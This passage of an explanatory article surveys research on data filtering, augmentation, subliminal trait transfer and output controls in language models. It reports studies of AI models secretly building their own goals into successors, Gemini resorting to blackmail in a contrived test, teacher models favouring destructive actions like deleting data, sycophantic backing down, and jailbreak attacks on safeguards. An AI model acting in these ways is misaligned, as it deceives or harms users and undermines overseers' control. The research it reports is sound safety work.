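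Tests like StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs are poor predictors of how a model behaves in use. According to Trhlik and colleagues, earlier studies found only a limited correlation between such tests and a model's bias on actual tasks, and only limited agreement between StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. The limited correlation with actual tasks makes sense, because both tests compare the probabilities a model assigns to sentences that somebody else wrote. A chatbot may assign a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence than to its alternative and still never write either, because its replies also depend on the prompt and on fine-tuning. A model that sorts job applications could also treat people unfairly in ways that no test sentence mentions.

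### Dropping toxic sentences

Trhlik and colleagues directly tested whether removing toxic text reduces stereotyping. Pretraining BERT takes more than 500 hours on a graphics processor, so they used a BabyLM, which took just over 30 hours per training run. A BabyLM is trained on about as many words as a 13-year-old has heard, in this case about 100 million words of speech to children, children's books, subtitles, Wikipedia articles and similar text. Like BERT, the model learns to fill in hidden words instead of predicting the next one.

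Classifiers flagged 3.39% of the sentences in the corpus as toxic or hateful. The researchers read 200 of these, and the vast majority did contain slurs or very aggressive language.

Trhlik and colleagues trained the same model on several altered versions of the corpus. The table compares each resulting model with the one trained on the original. Bias is the average of the StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs scores, and performance is the average score on tests of grammar and basic world knowledge. The table uses words instead of numbers because the researchers plot the results as curves over 140,000 training steps.

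| Change to the corpus | Bias | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic sentences dropped | clearly lower | slightly lower |
| As many harmless sentences dropped | no comparable fall | slightly lower |
| Toxic sentences rewritten | slightly lower | slightly higher |
| Copies added with genders swapped | clearly lower | lower at first, then close to the original |
| As many random copies added | slightly lower | same loss as with swapped copies |
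| Race and gender terms changed at random | lower than with swapped copies | slightly higher |

Dropping the toxic sentences reduced measured bias, which suggests that filtering can affect stereotypes. It also lowered performance slightly, which could explain the reduction because weaker models tend to look less biased. The control in the second row makes the result much more convincing, because dropping harmless sentences lowered performance equally but did not reduce bias as much.

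The size of the corpus may help explain why the filter worked. Words for Muslims made up 0.007% of the corpus, or roughly 7,000 words, and words for Black people 0.035%, or about 35,000. If much of the text about a rarely mentioned group is in toxic sentences, removing them can greatly change the balance of the remaining text about that group. Such a change is less likely for gender, since male and female terms totaled about three million words. Trhlik and colleagues report an average over many kinds of stereotype, so their result doesn't show which ones weakened.

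Rewriting the toxic sentences had surprisingly little effect. The researchers used Llama 3.3, a model from Meta, to make each sentence harmless, and discarded only the 0.42% that it couldn't fix. They suspect that the rewrites added Llama's own style and biases to the corpus. Another possible explanation is that they instructed Llama to remove the toxicity without changing the meaning, and a polite sentence that describes a group as lazy still links the group with laziness. If so, the result supports what Bender and colleagues said in 2021 about bias that doesn't depend on rude words.

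### Adding sentences with the genders swapped

Counterfactual data augmentation also clearly reduced bias. Trhlik and colleagues added gender-swapped copies to the corpus, making it about 59% larger. The model learned some aspects of language more slowly at first but nearly caught up with longer training, and its bias stayed well below that of the original model. Adding the same number of random duplicates slowed learning just as much but reduced bias only a little, so most of the benefit came from the balance between genders. Four runs with different random starting points gave similar results.

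The swapped copies deal only with gender. A related method, perturbation augmentation, uses another language model to change references to race and gender at random. In one passage, the model turned a girl called Catherine into a boy called Cameron. It altered 84.9% of the passages, nearly always by changing gender. The method reduced bias more than the swapped copies did and slightly improved performance. The researchers think the rewritten text was more varied, and that the rewriting model may also have tidied some badly written sentences.

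Balancing text can also reduce bias after pretraining. Trhlik and colleagues further trained BERT and two BabyLMs on 10 million words of Wikipedia with gender or race terms balanced. All three models became less biased, but they also lost some performance. Balancing gender had a stronger effect than balancing race.

These results apply only partly to large chatbots. The small model and BERT responded similarly to several treatments applied after pretraining, with a correlation of 0.98. But that figure is calculated from the combination of bias and performance changes that agrees best between the two models, so it tends to be high when few treatments are compared. None of the treatments involved filtering a pretraining corpus. BERT is also a small model, released in 2018, and it fills in missing words rather than writing replies.

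The corpus also had an unusually high share of toxic sentences (3.12%, against 0.95% in the researchers' reconstruction of BERT's training text), so the filter had more to remove. In a corpus thousands of times larger, the same stereotypes would appear in many more non-toxic sentences, and a model might learn them from those alone. Trhlik and colleagues recommend using BabyLMs to find promising methods, which researchers should then test on larger models. Their experiments show that removing toxic text can weaken stereotypes, but they don't measure the effect in a model like Claude or GPT-6.

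### Early attempts to remove toxicity

Researchers had been trying to make language models less toxic for several years before this. In *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), Gehman and colleagues further trained GPT-2 on about 150,000 non-toxic documents from a web collection, and trained another copy on toxic documents for comparison. They tested such models with a set of 100,000 prompts, generating 25 continuations of each. This kind of training follows the original pretraining, so the model has already learned from the abusive text whose effects the extra training is supposed to counteract.

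Filtering before pretraining avoids this problem but has its own drawbacks. EleutherAI cites a 2021 study by Welbl and colleagues on how filtering can lower a dataset's quality. It cites the same study, and another from 2021 by Xu and colleagues, on cultural biases in deciding what to remove. These biases are likely to harm the groups whose writing the C4 blocklist removed most often.

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites a study that found a less obvious drawback of filtering out toxic text. The study, *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre and colleagues, 2023), found that filtering made models worse at identifying toxicity and lowered their scores on questions in most subject areas. Goldberg had predicted in 2021 that models would become worse at identifying toxicity. This matters even to developers who only want a polite chatbot, because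 a model that can't recognise insults may have trouble avoiding them.

### Training on 4chan

Li and colleagues tested this idea by adding toxic text to the training data. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on the same 20 billion tokens of C4, plus between 0% and 25% of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They then tried several ways of making the trained models less toxic. They gave the models prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of toxic and harmless statements about 13 groups, and used Perspective API to score the toxicity of the continuations from 0 to 100. The table compares a model trained on C4 alone with one trained on a mixture with 10% toxic text.

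| Treatment after pretraining | C4 alone | With 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Without any treatment, the model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the other, so a developer who releases a base model has good reason to filter. After every treatment, the 4chan model was the less toxic of the two, though with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example replies, the difference was less than two points. Preference training, which rewards a model for favouring the better of two replies, worked much better on the 4chan model than on the other.

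The largest improvements came from steering. Researchers first find a direction in the model's internal activity that separates toxic from harmless text. They then push the activity away from toxicity while the model is writing. Li and colleagues think that this works better if the model has learned toxicity as a distinct concept. A model has to store more features than it has dimensions to put them in, so the directions of some features overlap. Treating each direction as an arrow of length 1, they measure the overlap for feature i as

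overlap = largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| for any other feature j

The overlap is 0 if a feature's arrow is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them. If "toxic" points nearly the same way as some harmless concept, pushing the model away from one also disturbs the other. In a tiny model with four dimensions and 12 features, a feature that was rare in training overlapped heavily with others, and the overlap shrank as the researchers added more examples of it.

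The evidence from the real model is weaker. Training on 4chan made simple classifiers that use the model's internal activity only about one point better at detecting toxicity, on average. Steering also made the model worse at predicting ordinary web text. At the strong setting, the 4chan model's average prediction loss rose from 2.62 to 3.23, which means the probability of the correct token fell by almost half in a typical case (e^−0.61 ≈ 0.54). In the C4 model, the same setting lowered that probability by about a quarter. If toxicity were simply easier to separate in the 4chan model, steering should have done less damage, so the setting may just have steered that model more strongly.

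A fairer comparison is between models that lost similar amounts of ability. Medium steering raised the 4chan model's penalty to 2.85, close to the C4 model's 2.88 under strong steering. At these settings, the 4chan model was much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on *RealToxicityPrompts* (14.3 against 13.3). The 4chan data therefore still helped on ToxiGen, but its benefit on *RealToxicityPrompts* depended on the strength of steering.

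Li and colleagues also attacked the models with strings of text that a program had optimised to make them comply with harmful requests. With strong steering, the attack succeeded on 46% of prompts for the C4 model and 38.5% for the 4chan model. They used only 200 prompts, so the gap could be partly chance. Steering worked best when about 10% of the training data was toxic text, and the researchers describe 25% as an exaggerated amount that they don't recommend.

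### Training only on safe text

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion about filtering but proposed a different remedy. They graded web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful) and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections of it. Every model had the same instruction tuning, which included examples of refusals, and nearly all of them refused harmful requests afterwards. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on harmless school maths problems, which are known to weaken refusals, and tested them again.

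A model trained on unfiltered text complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, while one trained only on text graded 0, the safest grade, complied with 43.8%. Maini and colleagues conclude that the filtered model hadn't learned how to respond to unsafe patterns because it had never seen them.

Rewriting the harmful text worked better. For milder material, another model wrote versions that explained the context and the harm. For example, a web page offering a postcard of a lynching in Minnesota became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. Adding these versions to the safe text reduced compliance to 33.6%. The researchers turned the worst material into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request and explains why, which reduced compliance to 25.1%. Turning those dialogues into articles with a moral lesson reduced it to 20.0%.

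The five-point increase from filtering is less certain than the later improvements. Keeping only the safest text makes a corpus smaller and less varied, and Maini and colleagues describe no control like the one in the BabyLM study, where researchers removed harmless sentences instead. The test also measures whether a model helps people do harm, and a model could comply with more harmful requests but still produce fewer insults when nobody asks for them.

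In a follow-up by some of the same researchers, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models on 600 billion tokens and varied when the rewritten text and refusals entered the corpus. With ordinary text generation, the base model trained only on safe text was the least safe. The safest models began with safe text and received the rewritten text and refusals after 20% or 60% of training. The researchers had also marked harmful passages in the corpus with a warning token. When they used a generation method that dropped drafts likely to lead to that token, including the marked text from the beginning worked best, probably because the model had longer to learn what the token meant.

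Neither study shows that a model needs raw abuse in its training data. The better models in Maini and colleagues' comparison were trained on rewritten text, which covered lynchings and racism without reproducing the original pages. The safe-only models had neither the harmful text nor the lessons about it, and the lack of lessons may be why they did worse. Rathi and Radford's model refused medical questions better after they removed medical words from its training text. A model evidently needs some way to recognise what it should refuse, but this can come from an explanation, a set of refusals or sometimes the unfamiliarity of the subject. The 4chan experiment is stronger evidence for including raw abuse because it used no explanations, though it didn't compare 4chan posts with text that describes them.

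### Knowledge and propensities

These results seem surprising given *Deep Ignorance*, where filtering removed biology knowledge that was hard to restore. EleutherAI speculates that a filter can remove most sources of precise facts because they come from a small part of a corpus, whereas a propensity such as toxicity needs no precise facts and can emerge from text that no filter would flag. On this view, the idea that a model must understand bad behaviour to resist it applies to propensities but not to knowledge. The researchers also tested models from the *Safety Pretraining* project and found that filtering didn't consistently make them harder to corrupt through fine-tuning. A prompt containing several examples of bad behaviour also made them behave badly.

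*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) is a useful comparison because it applies filtering methods close to EleutherAI's to a propensity. The researchers tested whether a model learns to misbehave from stories and articles about AI systems that misbehave. Each question puts the model in the position of an AI and offers two choices. In one, the model is designing its successor and can either build in the developers' goals or secretly build in its own. The researchers call the second choice misaligned.

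Their blocklist removed 9.3% of the pretraining documents, including general discussion of AI and negative portrayals of intelligent machines such as HAL 9000. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and also made versions with about 1% synthetic documents, in which an AI faced similar situations and behaved either well or badly. The table shows how often each model picked the misaligned choice before and after the same fine-tuning.

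| Training text | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 30.8% |
| Unfiltered, with bad examples throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| Unfiltered, with bad examples only near the end | 67.2% | 44.6% |
| Unfiltered, with good examples throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% |
| Filtered, with good examples throughout | 4.2% | 15.6% |

Filtering reduced the propensity by 14 percentage points in the base model, which doesn't fit a simple rule that filters work on knowledge but not on propensities. Failure to understand the questions can't fully explain the reduction, because it would lead to random choices and a score of about 50%, and the filtered model's score moved away from 50%. On a separate personality test, though, the filtered model scored closer to chance than the unfiltered one, which made it appear to have more negative traits. Fine-tuning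 later reduced the 14-point gap to about four points.

This filter may have worked partly because writing about AI, like writing about viruses, has a vocabulary that a blocklist can match. A classifier could also find the toxic sentences in the BabyLM corpus fairly easily. A filter's effectiveness seems to depend at least partly on how much of the relevant text it can identify, whether that text teaches a fact or a way of behaving. EleutherAI's distinction is still useful because many propensities, including most everyday stereotypes, come from text spread across the whole corpus.

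The third row of the table supports the other half of EleutherAI's conjecture. Bad examples throughout pretraining made the base model worse, but after fine-tuning it chose the misaligned option less often than either the unfiltered or the filtered model. Like Li and colleagues, Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure makes the behaviour easier to target later. A model given the bad examples only in the last tenth of pretraining was much worse before fine-tuning and remained worse afterwards. The researchers had the resources for only one training run of each kind, and they say they can't fully explain these differences.

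Adding good examples worked far better than filtering. The researchers had written the examples for situations in the test, which could have exaggerated the improvement, but the model did equally well on questions drawn from textbooks, for which they had written no examples. On those questions, its rate fell from 40% to 6%, compared with 22% for filtering. Its average score on general tests after fine-tuning was four points lower. Adding good examples and also removing text about AI lowered the rate further in the base model, but not consistently after fine-tuning.

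Knowledge and propensity still differ when a filter reduces both. A model that has never learned how a virus spreads can't explain it unless the prompt or a search result supplies the facts. But a model trained on few insults has still learned the words "ugly", "stupid" and "lazy", and how to apply an adjective to a group of people, so a user only needs to ask for an insult or give a few examples. Filtering for propensities therefore changes what a model does by default much more than what it can do.

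## Traits that survive filtered fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning data should be easier to clean than a web crawl, because the developer chooses every source and a capable language model can check each of the few hundred thousand examples. But other language models now write much of this data, and a model can pass on some of its traits through replies that contain no example of them.

### Data written by other models

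Developers often train a "student" model on replies from a stronger or more expensive "teacher", a practice known as distillation. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, call it a central tool for making cheaper models more capable, and say developers commonly assume a student learns mainly what the replies visibly contain. Developers also use models in training to filter pretraining text, label which of two replies is better and judge outputs, as Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) mention in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*.

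Most filters judge one example at a time, so they can catch a reply that insults someone but not a slight excess spread over the whole set. In an invented example, a teacher model opens 52% of its replies by agreeing with the user, while a neutral model would do so in 50%. No single reply is wrong, so a filter would keep them all. In 10,000 replies, however, the teacher would agree about 5,200 times instead of 5,000, and that difference is four times the standard deviation expected from chance, which is 50. The student trains on all the replies, so it can learn the excess. A developer could restore the balance by deleting 400 of the agreeing replies, but only after identifying the habit.

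### Preferences hidden in number lists

Cloud, Le and colleagues report an extreme case in *Subliminal learning* (2025). They used a system prompt, an instruction that comes before the user's message, to tell a teacher model that it loved owls. They then asked it to continue short lists of numbers. According to Feng and colleagues, the researchers typically requested up to ten more numbers of at most three digits and discarded any reply that contained anything else. They trained a student model, which started as the same base model, on the lists without the system prompt. Afterwards the student was more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues also passed on misaligned behaviour, and they used computer code and written-out reasoning as well as numbers.

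The size of the effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. Feng and colleagues used 25,800 lists from a teacher that had been told to love cats. A student whose parameters could all change freely named the cat 3% of the time. They trained another student with low-rank adaptation, a common method that saves computing resources by limiting each change to a few directions. At the tightest limit, this student named the cat 87% of the time. They reported each student at the learning rate that produced the strongest preference, so 87% is closer to a maximum than to a typical result. Adding new lists strengthened the transfer, but repeating the old ones did not have the same effect. Feng and colleagues suspect that limits and extra data both push the student towards simple changes that fit many lists at once and express the hidden preference more strongly.

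Yanagisawa and colleagues found much smaller effects in five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, each trained on 7,500 lists. The probability of naming the target animal, averaged over training, rose by 3 percentage points. It rose by 9.1 points in the largest Qwen model and not at all in the smallest. For some animals, it fell.

Stricter filtering has done little to stop the transfer. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) describes teachers that preferred destructive actions, such as deleting data. After a keyword filter had cleaned the teachers' records, a language model checked all 1,200 remaining examples and removed one. The model had caught all five destructive examples in a test, so it was able to detect them. Transfer averaged 41.8% over three runs, against 35.5% without the extra check. The apparent increase is probably noise, since results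 varied widely between runs. *The Balloon Effect* (2026) reports that correcting a visible pattern in a teacher's numbers did not detectably reduce what the students learned.

### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem, which Chauhan and Shah (2026) summarise in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*. It applies when the teacher and student start with the same parameters and the teacher has since changed only slightly. One small training step on any of the teacher's outputs then moves the student towards the teacher on average, whatever the outputs are about. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) adds the exception that the step may instead be at right angles to the direction in which the teacher changed.

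The reason is easiest to see when the training penalty is the squared difference between the two models' outputs. Let Δ be the change in the teacher's parameters since the shared start, and let J record how strongly each parameter affects the output for a given prompt. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ. To shrink that difference, training moves the student's parameters in the direction JᵀJΔ. How far this agrees with the teacher's own direction is

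Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so a small step never moves the student away from the teacher. The square is zero only when the teacher's change doesn't affect the output for that prompt. The argument doesn't depend on the prompt's subject, so lists of numbers can move the student toward the teacher just as sentences about owls can.

The theorem gives the direction in which the student's parameters move, but not how far they move. The student that named the cat only 3% of the time had the same starting point as its teacher, yet the effect was too weak to see. The theorem also concerns a teacher whose parameters have changed, whereas the owl-loving teacher had the same parameters as the student and was only given an added instruction. The theorem therefore only partly explains the result.

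Chauhan and Shah tested the condition in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The teacher had ten outputs for the digits and three untrained spare outputs. The student saw only random noise and learned to copy the spare outputs, yet it identified 54.3% of real digits, compared with 10% for guessing. When the teacher trained in larger steps, it drifted further from the starting point it shared with the student. The teacher still recognised 94.8% of the digits, but the two networks no longer organised information in the same way, and the student's accuracy fell to 10.4%.

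Transfer between language models through number lists is weak or absent when the teacher and student have different base models. Feng and colleagues found a little transfer in this case, and *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) also reports much weaker transfer between models than within one. Preferences transfer more easily between models when the teacher answers ordinary questions, even after a filter removes answers that hint at the preference. But Feng and colleagues note that the remaining answers contain subtle traces of the preference that people and language models can often spot. Conditional habits may be harder to pass on. One of the destructive teachers had learned to act destructively mainly after a trigger phrase, and its students did not inherit this behavior. However, that teacher was destructive in only half of its examples, so the signal may have been weaker.

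### How small correlations add up

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, offer a more general account, which also covers data that no special teacher wrote. It starts from a regularity that they call log-linearity. The log-probability of a reply is approximately the product of two vectors, one for the system prompt and one for the user's prompt together with the reply:

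log P(reply | prompt, system prompt) ≈ a(system prompt) · b(prompt, reply)

Each vector has about 10,000 numbers, which is very few considering how many texts a model can process. The score of a training example for a trait is the difference that an instruction to have the trait makes:

score = log P(reply | prompt, trait instruction) − log P(reply | prompt) ≈ [a(trait instruction) − a(no instruction)] · b(prompt, reply)

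A reply about loving owls would score high for an owl instruction. Most examples have nothing to do with owls, but their scores are rarely exactly zero. According to lecture notes by Syla and Li (2026), fine-tuning pulls the model's default vector, a(no instruction), in the direction of the sum of all the b vectors in the data. If 10,000 examples have an average score of 0.01, each looks unrelated to owls, but together they pull as hard as 100 examples with a score of 1. The model then behaves somewhat as if it had received the instruction.

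This explains the owl result. The teacher wrote its lists under the owl instruction, and the average score of replies generated this way equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, so it can never be negative. Unless the instruction has no effect on the numbers, the average is positive, and the lists slightly favour owls.

Aden-Ali and colleagues tested the idea on an existing dataset of paired replies, with one reply in each pair marked as better. They scored each pair for an instruction, such as answering in Spanish, then trained a student model on the highest-scoring pairs. The student answered in Spanish even though the data contained none. The method also worked for favourite animals and an "evil ruler" persona, and the effects carried over to other model families.

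That last result fits their assumption that different models have similar b vectors. It fits less well with the finding that number lists mostly fail to carry a preference between different models. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) used uniformly random numbers with no teacher, and changed models' favourite animals by leaving selected numbers out of the training penalty. The numbers that worked best differed between models, and even between training runs of the same model. Their note is preliminary, but it suggests that a filter can put a preference into data that had none. Other researchers trace subliminal learning to links between particular tokens, or to the few places in a list where teachers with different preferences would choose different numbers. Feng and colleagues say it is still disputed whether all these effects have one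 cause.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how often Olmo 3, an open model, gave a correct answer and then dropped it when the user objected. The model's actual preference training raised the rate from 12% to 32%. The user corrected a fact in only 11 of the roughly 260,000 pairs of replies in the training data, and none showed the model giving in wrongly. Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 examples with a method that had worked against other behaviours, but the rate hardly changed. They conclude that the signal was spread thinly over the whole dataset.

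*Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that social biases can also pass from one model to another through text with every mention of the group removed.

### Date confusion and blackmail in Gemini

In June 2026, Engels, Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind published two informal studies of where Gemini's habits come from. The first, *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, compares the finished versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The tests included ethical dilemmas, unsafe replies, needless refusals and cheating on programming tasks. The two versions of each model scored similarly, so the later reinforcement learning had apparently changed little. The team had not expected this and doesn't claim that it holds for other companies' models. One reader suggested that Google's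 reinforcement learning for safety may be weak. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the models' behavior came from pretraining and how much from fine-tuning.

The second study, Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, reports that filtering supervised fine-tuning data often works surprisingly badly as a way to remove unwanted traits. It examined three traits in Gemini: the model expressed distress when users kept telling it that it was wrong, sometimes doubted that the year was really 2026 when summarising documents from that year, and often resorted to blackmail when it came across an opportunity in a highly contrived test.

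To find the source of these traits, the team fine-tuned the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on different sets of replies to the same 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's training data. One set was Olmo's original training replies, written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote another. Date confusion and blackmail persisted after training on Gemini 3.1 Pro's replies but not after training on the original ones. Distress fell when the prompts changed, whichever model wrote the replies, and the team did not pursue it further.

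To find the prompts responsible, the team then singled out 734 for which either model's reply mentioned a date, and 540 for which either model played a role. The table shows what happened to date confusion when the team changed the first group, and to blackmail when it changed the second.

| Selected prompts | All other prompts | Trait after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's replies | Gemini's replies | present |
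| dropped | Gemini's replies | almost unchanged |
| Olmo's replies | Gemini's replies | gone |
| Gemini's replies | Olmo's replies | present |

The second row shows the effect of deleting the prompts, as a filter would, which barely changed the trait. The team had found the right 5% to 7% of the data, since changing who wrote the replies to those same prompts was enough to remove the trait or produce it.

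A lack of ability probably doesn't explain the blackmail result. Although Olmo itself almost never noticed that blackmail was possible, Gemini 3 Flash noticed the opportunity only slightly less often after training on Olmo's replies than after training on the others. When the Olmo-trained version did notice the opportunity, it was the least likely to use it.

Date confusion and blackmail changed when only the replies in the fine-tuning data changed. For these two traits, that is evidence against several of the seven explanations Google DeepMind started with. One was that pretraining had fixed the traits so firmly that no fine-tuning data could change them. Others were that the prompts had caused the traits, or had given the model too little guidance about situations like those in the tests.

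The team also argues against subliminal learning, because Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro have different starting points. The students also did not simply copy the teacher models that wrote their replies, since they were less confused about dates than their teachers but more prone to blackmail. The different starting points are a good argument against the version of subliminal learning that requires a shared one, but a weaker argument against log-linearity, which predicts some transfer between different models.

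Two explanations remain most plausible. The Gemini replies left after filtering may contain mild, hard-to-detect forms of the behaviour, and the model may generalise from them. Alternatively, the model may infer from the replies as a whole what kind of assistant would write them, then act like that assistant in situations the data no longer cover. When the team mixed Gemini's and Olmo's replies at random, date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share, which the team takes as mild evidence for the second explanation. However, the three traits responded differently to the same changes, so the model probably didn't learn a single Gemini-like quality that produces all three.

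Either explanation fits the finding that replacing replies works better than deleting them. When replies are deleted, the model learns how to treat a 2026 document from the remaining Gemini replies, whereas replacements give it hundreds of examples of what to do instead. The team still can't say which examples carry the traits, or which features of those examples are responsible. Blackmail is especially puzzling because it increased when Gemini's replies replaced Olmo's on just 89 prompts (less than 1% of the data), all of which came from a safety dataset and were refused by at least one of the two models. The team suspects that Gemini's readiness to role-play caused the increase.

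### Better audits and different teachers

Filters still help when the harm is visible in particular examples. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained models on openly harmful advice, which made them misbehave more widely. Filtering examples by their estimated contribution to this effect substantially reduced it. Broad traits spread thinly across the data are harder to filter out. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) compares several ways to stop a model from learning traits that researchers planted in its data, and filtering single tokens was less reliable than the alternatives for such traits.

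A developer can also examine a dataset as a whole. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that searches for a written instruction matching what the data would teach. On pairs selected by Aden-Ali and colleagues' method, it recovered prompts that reflected the hidden trait. People find it hard to predict what a dataset will teach. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026), machine-learning researchers read examples from 64 datasets and tried to predict a behaviour that each would cause. They were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and a leading language model was right 86% of the time. Ye and colleagues also mention a real case in which data meant to teach business skills made Claude Opus 4.7 less honest. Anthropic discovered this only after release and used the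 finding to improve the training of Opus 4.8.

Changing the training method may help, but the evidence conflicts. Yanagisawa and colleagues added a penalty that kept the student's predictions close to the base model's early in training and then faded out. With number lists, the penalty cut the average rise in the hidden preference from 3.0 points to 0.2. With worked solutions to maths problems, it cut the rise from 3.3 points to 0.85, and the students kept nearly all of their improvement in maths. Feng and colleagues, however, found that holding a student close to its starting point made the transfer stronger. Their penalties mostly acted on the parameters rather than the predictions, and they tuned each student to show the preference as strongly as possible. These differences may explain some of the disagreement. Until someone tests both penalties in the same set-up, developers can't rely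 on either.

The largest improvements came from changing the source of the data. In half of Olmo 3's preference data, a large Qwen model wrote all the preferred replies and a small one wrote all the rejected replies. The large model gave in to users 22.5 times as often as the small one, so the pairs rewarded giving in, along with any other trait that distinguished the two models. A model trained with these labels gave in 35% of the time. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels without changing the text, the rate fell to 0.6%.

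Few developers would want to reward the weaker model's replies, but they can use more teacher models. In the other large part of the data, the replies came from 23 models, and GPT-4.1 chose between them. Training on that part alone caused less than half of the increase. Anthropic reports on its Alignment Science Blog that better written and more varied training replies consistently lowered Claude's rate of misaligned behaviour in tests.

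However, students can also pick up traits from a new teacher. Google DeepMind also trained Gemini 3 Flash on replies from two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, and the students' scores for date confusion and blackmail tended to follow those of the model that wrote the replies. A developer who changes teachers therefore needs to test the new one for the trait before using its replies.

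## Why developers add controls on outputs

A model trained on carefully cleaned data still learns some unwanted associations, so developers add output controls, which shape or block the trained model's responses. The main ones are refusal training, system prompts, changes to token probabilities, and guardrails. These controls work if they keep the results of an association from reaching the user, even if the association remains in the model.

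### Refusal training

To train a model to refuse, developers collect harmful requests, pair each with a suitable refusal and fine-tune the model on the pairs. The model learns to give the opening words of a refusal a high probability after a request of that kind. Preference training usually follows. People, or another model, compare two replies to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to give the better reply a higher score. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring replies more probable, with a penalty for moving too far from the model's earlier behaviour. If this training reached its ideal end point, the odds between any two replies A and B would be

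odds after = odds before × e^((score of A − score of B) / β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that β is 1 and that an abusive reply scores 5 points lower than a polite one. Training then divides the odds of the abusive reply by e⁵, or about 150, but never brings them to zero.

If A and B have the same score, their relative odds don't change. For example, a reward model may score a story about a female nurse and one about a male nurse equally, and preference training then keeps the odds between them the same as after pretraining. The formula is only a guide, because real training stops short of the ideal and what a model learns on one prompt spreads to others. But it shows how a model could stop insulting people while keeping its stereotypes.

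### System prompts, token probabilities and guardrails

A system prompt adds an instruction to the input x in P(y | x) without changing the model's parameters. A developer can rewrite the instruction in minutes, but the rest of the conversation also affects the output, and the instruction's effect can depend on its wording.

Developers can also change a model's token probabilities as it writes. Suppose that after "The nurse said that" a model gives "she" a probability of 0.6, "he" 0.3 and all other tokens combined 0.1. If a program halves the probability of "she" to 0.3, then divides each probability by the new total of 0.7 so that they add up to 1 again, the model picks "she" and "he" equally often, about 43% of the time each. The same rule would make "she" less likely in a sentence about a queen. More selective methods estimate how a draft is likely to continue. Sam and colleagues used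 one to drop drafts likely to lead to a warning token.

A guardrail blocks any prompt or reply that scores above a threshold, without changing the model or its probabilities. It has the same tradeoff between recall and precision as a data filter, but its mistakes affect one conversation at a time rather than what the model learns, and a developer can find them by looking at what it blocked.

### Why filtering isn't enough

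Filters miss some text, and users can put harmful material in the prompt. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* answered biology questions using material in their prompts. The harm in a piece of information also depends on who is asking and why, which even a perfect filter could not take into account. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the example of a model that should help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, which the law controls most tightly. Both tasks draw on the same chemistry, so a filter strict enough to stop the model from helping make these chemicals would probably also make it worse at the homework.

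Filtering training data also gives every user the same model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are one underlying model. The public gets Fable, which has strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, and organisations with a beneficial use in those fields can apply for Mythos. If Anthropic had removed biology from the training data, the organisations using Mythos would have lost that knowledge too.

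Developers also change their rules after training. In August 2026, Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocked by about 85% (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). The company wanted fewer false alarms but still blocked work with both peaceful and harmful uses, such as virology and toxicology. The next version also relaxed a cybersecurity rule. It lets users look for security flaws in source code, which defenders usually have, but not in compiled programs, where the search is more often a step in an attack.

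Changes in the other direction can be urgent. The United States imposed export controls because of a jailbreak, a prompting technique that gets around a model's safeguards. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier in Fable 5 blocks this technique in over 99% of cases. Developers can retrain and replace a small classifier without changing the model. If they changed a data filter instead, they would have to repeat pretraining, or train the model further and hope that the change lasted.

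### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

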